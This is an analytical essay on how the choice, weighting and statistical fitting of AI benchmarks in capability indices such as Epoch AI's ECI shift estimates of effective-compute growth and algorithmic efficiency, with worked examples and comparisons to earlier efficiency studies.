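# How the choice and weighting of benchmarks changes estimates of effective-compute growth

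## How a benchmark index becomes a growth rate of effective compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score AI models, usually by the share they get right. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified consists of repairs to real software projects. A single benchmark can track progress only for a while, because weak models all score near zero on it and strong ones all score near 100%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that models reach the upper end of most benchmarks within years or even months of the benchmark's release. To follow progress for longer, several organisations combine many benchmarks into a capability index, which gives each model a single number.

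Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Models improve partly because developers use more training compute and partly because they use a better recipe, meaning better algorithms and data. Effective compute combines both kinds of improvement in one unit. It is the training compute that a fixed reference recipe would need to match a model's score. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP using a new recipe, and the reference recipe would need 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match its score. The model's effective compute is 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the better recipe accounts for the factor of six.

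The implied growth rate is the yearly factor by which effective compute grows, as estimated from an index. It includes growth in physical compute, so dividing it by the yearly growth factor of physical compute gives the efficiency gain.

Converting index points into a factor of compute is useful for two reasons. First, index points have no natural size. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. A factor of compute at least refers to something a developer could in principle buy. Second, the conversion separates progress that comes from spending from progress that comes from better methods, and forecasts depend heavily on that split. If the growth of training runs slows, only the progress from better methods continues at its old pace. That progress also matters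 in the debate over whether AI systems that automate AI research could drive rapid progress without many more chips.

### Two kinds of index

The simpler kind is a weighted average. A well-known example is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 averages nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each weighted 25%. Individual evaluations within a category have different weights. FrontierCode 2.0, a set of code changes to open-source repositories, counts for 15% of the index, and GDP.pdf, which tests reasoning over long professional documents, counts for 5%. A gain of ten percentage points on FrontierCode 2.0 therefore raises the index by 1.5 points, while the same gain on GDP.pdf raises it by 0.5.

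People choose these weights and change them. In version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave 30% to agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools), 20% to coding, 30% to general ability and 20% to scientific reasoning. People also choose how to scale the scores. One of the nine evaluations yields an Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head results, as in chess. Artificial Analysis turns it into a score between 0 and 1 by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A different divisor would change how much a given improvement on that evaluation adds to the index.

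The other kind of index is a fitted scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, is the main example, and it draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its core is one equation, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes from item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, the number that becomes its ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The slope α, which test designers call discrimination, sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the equation gives a score of 50%.

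Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at ECI 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, and a model at ECI 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

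Epoch estimates C, D and α together from the observed scores. It can do this because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, which links the benchmarks to one another. People choose which benchmarks to include, but they don't set the weights by hand. A benchmark's weight depends on its slope, among other things.

The fit does not use release dates or training compute. An index built on an assumed link between capability and compute could not be used to measure that link.

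### From capability to compute

Ho, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the method behind the ECI and converted its scale into compute. They fitted the equation to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They excluded models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Their scale uses smaller numbers than the ECI. GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scores 2.65.

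They then assumed a straight line between capability and the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The compute slope k is how many index units a model gains when ln F rises by one and the recipe stays the same. The intercept b represents recipe quality. A better recipe has a higher b and reaches the same C with less F. A gain of ΔC is therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by exp(ΔC/k).

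k is hard to measure because developers have raised compute and improved their recipes at the same time, so the slope of a line fitted through all models includes some of the gains from better recipes. Ho and colleagues therefore estimated the slope within reference families, which are groups of models that share a recipe and differ in size. They had enough data for three families, LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, all from Meta and with four models each. The average slope was 0.168, which means that doubling training compute adds about 0.12 units. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1.05 units apart.

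Given k, we can calculate b for every model with a known F, and the trend in b over time measures improvement in the recipes. Among frontier models (those that set a new best at release), excluding distilled ones, which learn partly from a larger model's outputs, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing this by k (0.168) and exponentiating gives about 6. Ho and colleagues therefore estimate an efficiency gain of roughly 6× a year, so each year a developer needs about a sixth of the previous year's training compute to reach the same capability.

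The same conversion implies a growth rate for effective compute, including physical compute, that Ho and colleagues do not report. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), and exp(0.55/0.168) is about 26, so effective compute would be growing about 26× a year. Dividing 26 by 6 leaves roughly 4.5× a year for physical compute. This figure is approximate because the 0.55 comes from all frontier models and the 0.297 only from the non-distilled ones.

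Both the 6 and the 26 are uncertain. The confidence interval on the frontier trend alone gives a range of about 15 to 54 for the 26, and uncertainty in k widens that range considerably. In the table, the first three columns of figures come from Ho and colleagues, and the last applies the calculation above to each family, using its rounded k.

| Reference family | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency gain per year (95% interval) | Implied growth rate, exp(0.55/k) |
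|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2–10) | about 21× |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1–10) | about 16× |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7–50) | about 100× |
| Average of the three | 0.168 | 0.297 | 6× | about 26× |

Ho and colleagues' range for the efficiency gain, 1× to 50×, runs from the lowest end of these intervals to the highest. A small k raises the estimated gain in two ways. It is the divisor in the exponent, and it also means that more of the observed progress is attributed to b, which is why the yearly rise in b is largest for LLaMA 3.1. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure than of the others, but they found no strong reason to drop it.

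They also tried other routes to the same quantity:

- A single line through every model with a compute estimate gives k = 0.22 and an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year at the capability frontier. They expect this method to overstate k, for the reason given above.
- A regression on compute and release date together gives about 20× a year.
- A search for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute gives a median of about 10×, with single estimates from 2× to 400×.

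The last method is fragile. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Carelessly annualizing that one comparison would give an improvement of 5¹² a year. Ho and colleagues place more confidence in the family-based estimate. The alternatives still give broadly similar answers, well above 1× and probably in single or low double digits.

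The assumption that k stays the same at every scale is more worrying than the choice of regression. Ho and colleagues say they lack the data to test it, and the conversion is applied to models that score far above the reference families. In Epoch AI's current ECI data, the smallest LLaMA scores 96 and the largest LLaMA 3.1 scores 129, while GPT-5 scores 150 and the best model of June 2026 scores about 162. If multiplying compute by a given factor raises capability more at those higher scores than it did for LLaMA, the 6× and 26× estimates are both too high, and if it raises capability less, they are too low.

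The other assumption is that b measures the recipe, but it absorbs everything that raises scores without raising F. Better data belongs there by definition. But a model that spends longer reasoning over each answer also scores higher, and the equation counts that as a more efficient recipe even though the gain takes extra computation at the time of use. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier trend nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. With the same k, those slopes give about 8× and about 60× a year. Because the conversion is exponential, a near doubling of the trend becomes roughly a sevenfold difference, and the 26× figure is an average over two rather different periods.

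### Points per year, and what they leave open

The published ECI uses points instead of the paper's units. In Epoch AI's newest figures, from data dated 1 September 2026, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). Non-reasoning models advanced by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, which combined all models and split the series at April 2024, was about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 after.

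The ECI scale is arbitrary because the equation fits equally well if the whole scale is stretched or shifted. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI states that changes in the slope of an ECI trend are meaningful, but the absolute slope is not.

For the conversion this arbitrariness is harmless. Stretch the scale tenfold and ΔC grows tenfold, but so does k, and exp(ΔC/k) stays where it was. A rough check is possible with the two anchor models, which lie 0.84 units apart in the paper and 20 points apart in the ECI. Fourteen points a year then correspond to about 0.59 units, not far from the 0.55 of the paper, and with k = 0.168 to an implied growth rate of about 33× a year. (Epoch has since changed both the benchmarks and the fitting method, so this is only an order of magnitude.)

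Changing the benchmarks need not stretch the scale evenly. It can raise the yearly gain of frontier models while barely changing the gap between a small and a large LLaMA, or the reverse. The ratio ΔC/k then changes, and the growth rate changes exponentially with it. Ho and colleagues refitted the scale on many subsets of their benchmarks, including 100 random selections. They acknowledge that the fit is sensitive to which benchmarks it includes, and that theirs probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering, but its method scales them all to rise at the overall pace (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*), so they cannot show whether one domain is moving faster than another. With a different benchmark mix, the same steps might have given 10× or 100× a year instead of 26×.

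## Why the benchmark mix changes the answer

The effect of the benchmark mix is easiest to see in a plain weighted average, because the algebra is short. A fitted index such as the ECI also behaves much like an average, but its weights shift as models improve.

### The growth rate of an averaged index

Suppose an index covers several domains, such as mathematics and factual recall, and gives domain d the weight w_d. The weights add up to 1. Two quantities describe each domain:

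- The yearly gain s_d is the number of units that frontier models gain in the domain per year.
- The compute slope k_d is k measured on that domain alone.

If the domain were an index of its own, its effective compute would grow by a factor of exp(g_d) a year, where

g_d = s_d / k_d

Since the index is an average, its frontier rises by Σ w_d s_d a year (Σ means the sum over all domains), and its compute slope is Σ w_d k_d. The ratio of the two is the index's growth rate in logarithms. With s_d written as k_d g_d, it becomes

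g = Σ w_d k_d g_d / Σ w_d k_d

The estimate g is a weighted mean of the domains' growth rates, g_d. As long as more compute helps in every domain, g must lie between the slowest and fastest of these rates. The choice of weights can put it almost anywhere in that range. The mix is irrelevant only if every domain has the same g_d.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. If mathematics has a yearly gain of 0.8 and a compute slope of 0.15, g is 5.33 and effective compute in mathematics grows about 207× a year. If recall has a yearly gain of 0.3 and a compute slope of 0.2, g is 1.5 and effective compute in recall grows about 4.5× a year.

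| Weight of mathematics in the index | Yearly gain | Compute slope | Share of mathematics in g | Implied growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.200 | 0% | about 4.5× |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.190 | 16% | about 8× |
| 50% | 0.55 | 0.175 | 43% | about 23× |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.160 | 75% | about 79× |
| 100% | 0.80 | 0.150 | 100% | about 207× |

Every row uses the same models with different weights. Starting from an even split, moving ten percentage points of weight from recall to mathematics raises the implied rate from 23× to 34×, and moving ten points the other way lowers it to 16×. Nobody has a principled reason to prefer 50% mathematics to 60%, so with a gap this large between domains, the second digit of any published rate would be meaningless and the first would be doubtful.

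The even split happens to give a yearly gain of 0.55 and a slope of 0.175, close to the 0.55 and 0.168 that Ho and colleagues measured. An index's totals therefore cannot show how far apart its domains are. Two domains that both grow at 23× would produce the same totals as one at 207× and one at 4.5×, but changing the weights would leave the result unchanged only if both grew at 23×.

A domain's share in g depends on w_d k_d, so at equal weight, a domain that gains more units from extra compute has a larger share. In the even split, mathematics has half the weight but a 43% share because its slope is lower. The result is therefore 23× rather than 30×, which is the geometric mean of 207 and 4.5.

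The units used to score each domain are therefore part of the mix. Doubling all the scores in one domain doubles both s_d and k_d. The domain's own growth rate stays the same, but w_d k_d doubles, as it would if the domain's weight were doubled. For example, Artificial Analysis's index includes an Elo-based evaluation, from which the company subtracts 500 before dividing by 2,000. The subtraction has no effect on the growth rate because it cancels in every difference between models. But dividing by 1,000 instead would affect the overall growth rate as much as doubling the evaluation's official weight.

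A domain where training compute barely helps can raise an index's growth rate even at a small weight. For example, an invented tool-use domain with a yearly gain of 0.5 and a compute slope of only 0.02 has a growth rate of exp(25), or about 70 billion× a year, on its own. This absurd figure means only that nobody could have achieved the gains by scaling up the old recipe. If the domain gets 10% of the weight in the even split, taken equally from the other two domains, the implied rate rises from 23× to about 30×, because the domain adds to the index's yearly gain but hardly at all to its compute slope. The index's rate doesn't look absurd, but part of it depends on a comparison that makes little sense.

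The estimated efficiency gain depends on the benchmark mix as much as effective-compute growth does. Physical compute grows at the same rate whatever the index contains, so removing it divides every row of the table by the same number. If physical compute grows about 4.5× a year, roughly what Ho and colleagues' figures imply, the efficiency gain is 1.8× a year when mathematics makes up 20% of the index and about 18× when it makes up 80%. An index made up only of recall benchmarks would show no gain from better recipes.

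### Fast progress in points is not fast growth in effective compute

An index weighted toward the benchmarks that have moved fastest does not necessarily imply faster growth of effective compute, because g is the yearly gain divided by the compute slope. Suppose coding, in another invented example, gains 0.8 units a year like mathematics but has a compute slope of 0.4. Its g is then 2, and its effective compute grows about 7× a year, against 207× for mathematics. Frontier models improve equally fast in both, but a larger model trained with the old recipe would also have improved a great deal in coding.

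Conversely, a domain that gains only 0.3 units a year can have faster growth than coding if its compute slope is 0.1 (g is then 3, or about 20× a year). Working out whether a change of weights would raise or lower the implied rate therefore requires a reference family's scores in each domain, as well as scores over time.

A related mistake is to take the yearly gain from one benchmark mix and the compute slope from another. This is easy to do because yearly gains are published often and compute slopes rarely, so an analyst with a new trend will use whatever compute slope k is available. The result need not lie between the domains' true rates. Coding, with a yearly gain of 0.8 and a compute slope of 0.4, grows at about 7× a year, and recall, with 0.3 and 0.2, grows at about 4.5×. Dividing coding's yearly gain by recall's compute slope gives exp(4), or about 55× a year, although no weighting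 of the two domains could give more than about 7×.

The figure of roughly 33× a year for the ECI since September 2024 contains a mild version of the error. It divides Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year by Ho and colleagues' k, which is about 4 points on the ECI scale, but the trend and k come from different sets of benchmarks. If k were 3 points on the newer set, the same trend would imply about 106× a year, and if it were 5 points, about 16×. Aligning the two scales at their anchor models cannot show which value is right, because it does not determine the gap between a small and a large LLaMA.

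### What rescaling an index can and cannot change

Stretching the whole score scale evenly does not affect the implied growth rate, because k changes by the same factor. Uneven rescaling mostly has little effect too, because effective compute is estimated by matching a new model to a reference model with the same score.

Suppose reference models trained with 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP score 40, 50 and 60, and a new model trained with 10²³ FLOP scores 60. The new model's effective compute is 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times its physical compute. If we square every score, the new model and the 10²⁵ FLOP reference model both score 3,600, so the new model's effective compute is unchanged. The same is true of any transformation that keeps the models in the same order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* therefore treats effective compute as one of the few hard numbers available,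 but stresses that ten times the effective compute does not make a model ten times as capable.

Matching also gives a more general version of the result for averages, one that doesn't assume straight lines or constant slopes. If a new model equals a 10²⁴ FLOP reference model in recall and a 10²⁶ FLOP reference model in mathematics, then the first reference model does no better than the new model in either domain, and the second does no worse. Any index that rises when a domain score rises must therefore put the new model's effective compute between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and the benchmark mix determines where in that hundredfold range it falls.

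This holds only if the reference family reaches the new model's score. Suppose the new model scores 70 and the best reference model scores 60. On the original scale, the reference recipe gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so extrapolation puts the match at 10²⁶ FLOP. On the squared scale, the last tenfold increase added 1,100 points and the new model is 1,300 above the best reference model, so the match moves to about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The change of scale raises the estimate by about half, even though the models and their ranking are the same.

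Current estimates are mostly extrapolated, since the best models score far above the largest LLaMA and only the assumed straight line connects them. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI scale as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Even if that is true, the two gains may require scaling compute by different factors.

Changing the benchmark mix can change the order of the models. For example, if model A scores 80 in mathematics and 40 in recall, and model B scores 50 and 65, A leads by 60 to 57.5 with equal weights. B leads by 60.5 to 52 if mathematics gets 30% of the weight. Stretching the scale of the finished index can't reverse a ranking in this way, so matching protects against arbitrary scales but not against arbitrary weights.

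### The hidden weights of a fitted index

Nobody sets the ECI's weights by hand. Its *FAQ* says only that benchmarks with more signal get more weight, but what that means can be worked out from the statistical model.

A score is informative if it changes a lot with capability compared with its noise, meaning the amount by which real scores scatter around the expected one. Write p for a model's expected score on a benchmark. Under the logistic curve, p rises by αp(1 − p) for each unit of capability. In the method that Epoch AI now uses, the scatter has a standard deviation of 2σ√(p(1 − p)), where σ is a number fitted separately for each benchmark. Statisticians measure information by squaring the rate of change and dividing by the squared standard deviation, which gives

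information = α²p(1 − p) / 4σ²

With the benchmarks' slopes and difficulties held fixed, a model's estimated capability is approximately a weighted average of the values implied by its individual scores. The weights are proportional to α²p(1 − p)/σ², since the 4 is the same for every benchmark. Other things equal, halving a benchmark's noise or doubling its slope quadruples its weight.

(The formula is an approximation and is weakest for scores very close to 0 or 100%. Epoch models the scatter with a beta distribution, which is lopsided there. With σ at 0.1, an exact calculation gives a score of 95% about 27% of the weight of a score of 50%, while the formula gives it 19%.)

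ARC-AGI and WeirdML are equally difficult but have different slopes, 0.21 and 0.08. For a model at that level of difficulty, and with equal noise, ARC-AGI counts (0.21/0.08)², or about seven times, as much as WeirdML. The slopes therefore give a set of abstract puzzles far more weight than a set of machine-learning tasks, although nobody chose that weighting.

The factor of seven holds only at that level of capability. Both benchmarks lose weight away from their midpoint, and the steeper one loses it faster:

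| Model's ECI | Expected score, ARC-AGI | Expected score, WeirdML | Weight of ARC-AGI relative to WeirdML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 4% | 23% | 1.4 |
| 145.4 | 50% | 50% | 6.9 |
| 155 | 88% | 68% | 3.3 |
| 162 | 97% | 79% | 1.2 |
| 170 | 99% | 88% | 0.4 |

These ratios follow from the published slopes and the approximate formula, assuming equal noise throughout. The two benchmarks count about equally for the best model of June 2026, which has an ECI of about 162. Somewhere above that score, the benchmark that counted less begins to count more. The weights of the benchmarks in the ECI therefore differ from model to model, even among models with scores on the same benchmarks.

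The *FAQ* also says that harder benchmarks are more informative about general capability. Under the formula, this holds only for models strong enough to score on them, because a weak model would get nearly zero on a benchmark far beyond its reach, and so would a model twice as good. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* reports that, by a rough count, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as older ones. At equal noise and equal expected scores, that would give a typical newer benchmark about 2.25 times the weight of an older one. The essay uses this pattern to argue that the index has tilted towards reasoning.

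### The statistical method also sets the weights

Ho and colleagues fitted their scale by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared gaps between actual and expected scores. This method assumes that scores are equally noisy on every benchmark and at every score level. The weight is then proportional to α²p²(1 − p)², so a nearly saturated benchmark loses its influence much sooner. Epoch AI has since moved the ECI to a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Alexander Barry's Epoch AI staff profile lists a report on the change by Emilia Álvarez and Barry, dated 4 November 2026.

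Ho and colleagues also tried replacing the logistic curve with a clipped straight line, on which scores rise evenly from 0 to 100% and then stop. A benchmark then keeps its full weight until a model reaches 100%, after which it has no weight. The table gives the weight of a single benchmark at different expected scores, as a percentage of its weight at 50%.

| Expected score | Logistic curve, least squares | Logistic curve, Epoch AI's current noise formula | Clipped line, least squares |
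|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 41% | 64% | 100% |
| 90% | 13% | 36% | 100% |
| 98% | under 1% | 8% | 100% |

So if a model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 50% on a new one, the paper's method bases its capability estimate almost entirely on the new benchmark, while the other two methods draw considerably on both. The data don't show which method is right. The clipped line explained 86.8% of the variance in Ho and colleagues' scores and the logistic curve 86.4%, and the two did about equally well in cross-validation, which tests predictions on scores left out of the fit. Two analysts with the same scores can therefore end up with different benchmark mixes, and neither has a good reason to switch based on quality of fit.

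The way scores are prepared has similar effects. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* explains that when a benchmark has a known share of faulty questions, the index rescales scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%. The original version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had errors in 43% of the questions in Tiers 1–3, its three easier levels, so a raw score of 50% on those tiers becomes about 88%. This moves a model's score from the middle of the range, where a benchmark is most informative, to near the top, where it is much less informative.

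The Bayesian model also has a prior, an assumption made before seeing any scores, that pulls the slopes towards a typical value. The pull is strongest for benchmarks with few results, so a newly added benchmark starts with a roughly average slope, and its weight moves to its own level as results come in. This is a sensible way to handle sparse data, but it also makes the mix at any given date depend on how much testing has happened.

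### Splitting a benchmark in two

The estimate also depends on how benchmarks are divided into entries. Ho and colleagues give the example of arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty. Their method uses only a model's average score on each benchmark, so the halves count as two benchmarks and the original questions get roughly double the weight, even though the models' answers have not changed.

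Each half has fewer questions and therefore noisier scores, but this lowers its weight too little to cancel the effect. It would cancel the effect if the noise came only from the luck of which questions were in the test. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam and the benchmark Ho and colleagues mention, has about 16,000 questions. For a model that scores 50%, that luck amounts to about 0.4 percentage points on the whole test and 0.6 on half of it. Epoch AI assumes a typical scatter of 10 points before seeing any data. Nearly all of that scatter comes from models being better or worse at certain kinds of task than their general level suggests, and both halves share that strength or weakness. The fit nevertheless treats the halves as two independent pieces of evidence that agree.

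Epoch AI avoids counting the old and corrected versions of FrontierMath twice. Both are in its list, but where a model has scores on both, only the corrected one enters the fit. The list also has separate entries for FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and Tier 4, for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and for OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, which test the use of a computer's desktop. Counting these separately is defensible because they are different tests. But to the extent that they measure the same strengths, each follow-up adds weight to its field, and popular fields get more follow-ups.

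Ho and colleagues would prefer to fit individual questions, which would remove the arbitrary boundaries between benchmarks, but many benchmarks lack question-level data. Such a fit would also give more weight to fields with more questions, so a field with 16,000 would outweigh one with 50 unless someone adjusted the weights. Ho and colleagues also point out that users of their method can choose a curated set of benchmarks or give extra weight to those they trust, which at least makes the choice explicit.

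### Old and new models sit on different benchmarks

Models mostly don't have scores on the same benchmarks, although everything so far assumes they do. In Ho and colleagues' data, the average model has about seven scores out of a possible 38. The current ECI covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, more than the 41 on Epoch's overview page. If nobody has run a benchmark on a model, that benchmark has no weight in the model's score.

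The gaps follow a pattern. Of the 59 benchmarks, 14 rely on developers' self-reported scores, and most of these are older question-answering tests such as HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and TriviaQA. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), a post from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, fitted a larger collection of benchmarks and separated four kinds of skill. One of these, Legacy QA, rests mainly on eight older question-answering tests. Nobody has run those eight on a model released after mid-2024, and most of the models last tested already scored around 90%.

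Epoch AI requires every model in its index to have at least four scores between 10% and 90%. This keeps out models whose scores are all at the floor or the ceiling. But an early LLaMA can meet the rule with four question-answering tests, while a frontier model can meet it with four tests of advanced mathematics and long software tasks.

A single index can build the mismatch error into the conversion to effective compute. The compute slope comes from the LLaMA families, which score 96 to 129 points on the index. A model at 120 should score about 0.5% on ARC-AGI, so its index score has to come from easier benchmarks. The yearly gain comes from frontier models, whose index scores come mainly from harder benchmarks. The estimate then divides the gain on one benchmark mix by the slope on another.

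Suppose that, for the invented domains above, coding has 20% of the weight and recall 80% where the reference family sits, giving a compute slope of 0.24. Among frontier models the weights are reversed, and the yearly gain is 0.7. The implied growth rate is exp(0.7/0.24), or about 18× a year, although coding on its own grows at about 7× and recall at 4.5×. This leaves aside any jump while the weights change. A fitted index with shifting weights can therefore give a growth rate outside the range of its domains, which an ordinary average with fixed weights cannot.

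The size of this error in the real estimates depends on the ratio of the compute slope on the frontier's benchmark mix to the slope on the LLaMA mix. If the two slopes are equal, there is no error. If the frontier slope is 20% lower than the 0.168 measured on the LLaMA families, Ho and colleagues' frontier trend implies growth of about 60× a year instead of 26×. If it is 20% higher, the trend implies about 15×.

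Measuring the ratio is hard for the same reason that the weights shift. Small reference models score close to zero on today's difficult benchmarks, so those scores are of little use for measuring how compute helps. Running the old question-answering tests on frontier models, as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's post proposes, would fill some of the gaps, but those models would probably score near the ceiling, where a score has little weight. A family of models of different sizes, trained with one recipe and able to score well above zero on the harder benchmarks, would help most. Of the three families behind the 0.168, LLaMA 3.1 comes closest to that, and its compute slope is the outlier.

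## What single benchmarks and domains show

Changing the benchmark mix changes the implied growth rate only if effective compute grows at different rates across the domains in it. People usually expect mathematics, coding and agentic tasks to imply faster growth than factual recall or perception. The evidence for this is weaker than they often suggest, mainly because few studies measure effective compute at all. The others compare models of equal size or track scores, prices or task lengths over time, and their results can't be converted into effective compute without further information.

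### Image recognition and the choice of threshold

The oldest of these measurements comes from image classification. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained AlexNet, a 2012 network, and a series of later designs on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They counted the FLOP each design needed to match AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy (the right label is among the model's five best guesses). EfficientNet, from 2019, needed 1/44 of AlexNet's compute, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, or grown roughly 1.7× a year. This is a measure of compute equivalence, and it includes only efficiency gains, not growth in physical compute.

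The factor of 44 depends on details of the experiment. AlexNet reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and if Hernandez and Brown had stopped it there, the factor would have been 30. Smoothing the schedule that lowers the learning rate often raised the newer networks' measured efficiency by 2–4×.

Hernandez and Brown also found that the compute needed to match ResNet-50, a stronger image classifier than AlexNet, fell 10-fold in four years, with efficiency doubling every 17 months. In machine translation, the Transformer matched an earlier system with a 61st of the compute after three years. That is about 3.9× a year, so language was already ahead of vision, at about 1.7× a year, in 2020. They found an 8-fold saving in Go within a year and a 5-fold saving in the video game Dota within two months, but each came mostly from one research group improving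 its own system. Annualizing the Dota figure would give about 25,000×, and Hernandez and Brown warn that these rates belong to a different regime.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, objected that the estimate depends heavily on the benchmark and score chosen. If the target is easy, old networks can reach it with moderately more compute, so newer algorithms seem to save little. If the target is hard, an old network might need arbitrarily large amounts of compute, so nearly all the progress looks algorithmic. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach different ImageNet accuracies had fallen. The last column converts their halving times into yearly factors.

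| Accuracy to be matched (top-1) | Halving time of the compute needed | Efficiency gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | about 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.5 months | about 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.7 months | about 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | about 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

(Top-1 accuracy counts only the model's best guess. AlexNet reaches about 63% on it.)

The halving times differ by a factor of about ten, but the yearly factors differ by a factor of more than 80,000, because the conversion is exponential. The bottom row is not credible, because at 88% the compute slope of the older recipes is close to zero, as it was in the invented tool-use domain.

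Between 60% and 80%, however, the choice of threshold hardly matters. Hernandez and Brown also found nearly the same doubling time at the AlexNet and ResNet-50 levels. The threshold matters a lot only near the limit of what older recipes can do. Capability indices tend to operate near that limit because their makers keep replacing saturated benchmarks with hard ones. The same issue arises in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which uses a composite index where each capability level yields its own rate.

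Hernandez and Brown guessed that scaling up an early game-playing system to the level of AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. They concluded that their 44× estimate probably understates progress, since it leaves out the breakthrough that made AlexNet's accuracy possible. When the factor becomes extremely large, they recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute. Erdil and Besiroglu fitted such a curve, with terms for compute, data and release year, and found that better algorithms halve compute requirements about every nine months (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 months), or roughly 2.5× a year (1.4× to 8×).

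In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to predict the next word of a text at a given quality halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a fall of roughly 2.8× a year. They used data from about 230 models on three text collections and excluded everything developers do after pre-training, the long initial phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Their preferred equation allows each collection its own constants but assumes one rate of progress for all three, so it can't show whether progress was faster on one kind of text than another.

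The efficiency gain from a recipe change can depend on scale. A newsletter post on software progress from Epoch AI describes an experiment in which the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older architecture at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the two curves are not parallel, a better recipe changes k as well as the intercept b, and the saving grows with the score to be matched. The same innovations will then produce a larger measured efficiency gain on a benchmark that only large models can do than on an easy one.

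### What the same improvement is worth on different tasks

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated the compute-equivalent gain from individual post-training enhancements. These are methods for improving a finished model, such as teaching it to use a calculator or prompting it to reason step by step. If a model trained with compute C reaches some score with an enhancement, and an unenhanced model would need compute C′ to reach that score, the gain is C′/C.

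They ran no experiments of their own and worked from published results, so many of their figures are lower bounds. Still, the gain from the same technique varied widely by task:

- Toolformer, a model that learned to call a calculator, a search engine and other tools, gained more than 20× on factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, more than 7× on question answering, and nothing significant on translation.
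- InstructGPT, which learned from human examples and preferences, gained more than 3,900× on following instructions, more than 130× on three language benchmarks, and little or nothing on many others.
- Step-by-step prompting gained about 9× on two sets of mathematical word problems, at least 9× on a set of common-sense questions about sport, and more than 67× on a puzzle about joining letters. On other mathematics benchmarks it gained less.

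The clearest comparison is Minerva, a version of Google's language model PaLM that received extra training on 118 GB of scientific papers. Its developers kept the mathematical notation that ordinary text cleaning strips out. Davidson and colleagues assumed that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute. They estimated the gain from the extra training alone and from the extra training combined with majority voting, in which the model solves each problem many times and submits its most common answer. The last column divides one estimate by the other.

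| Benchmark | Extra training alone | Extra training and majority voting | Extra factor from voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700× | 1,200,000× | about 700 |
| OCWCourses (university course problems) | 67× | 2,400× | about 36 |
| MMLU-STEM (multiple-choice science and maths) | 5× | 12× | about 2.4 |
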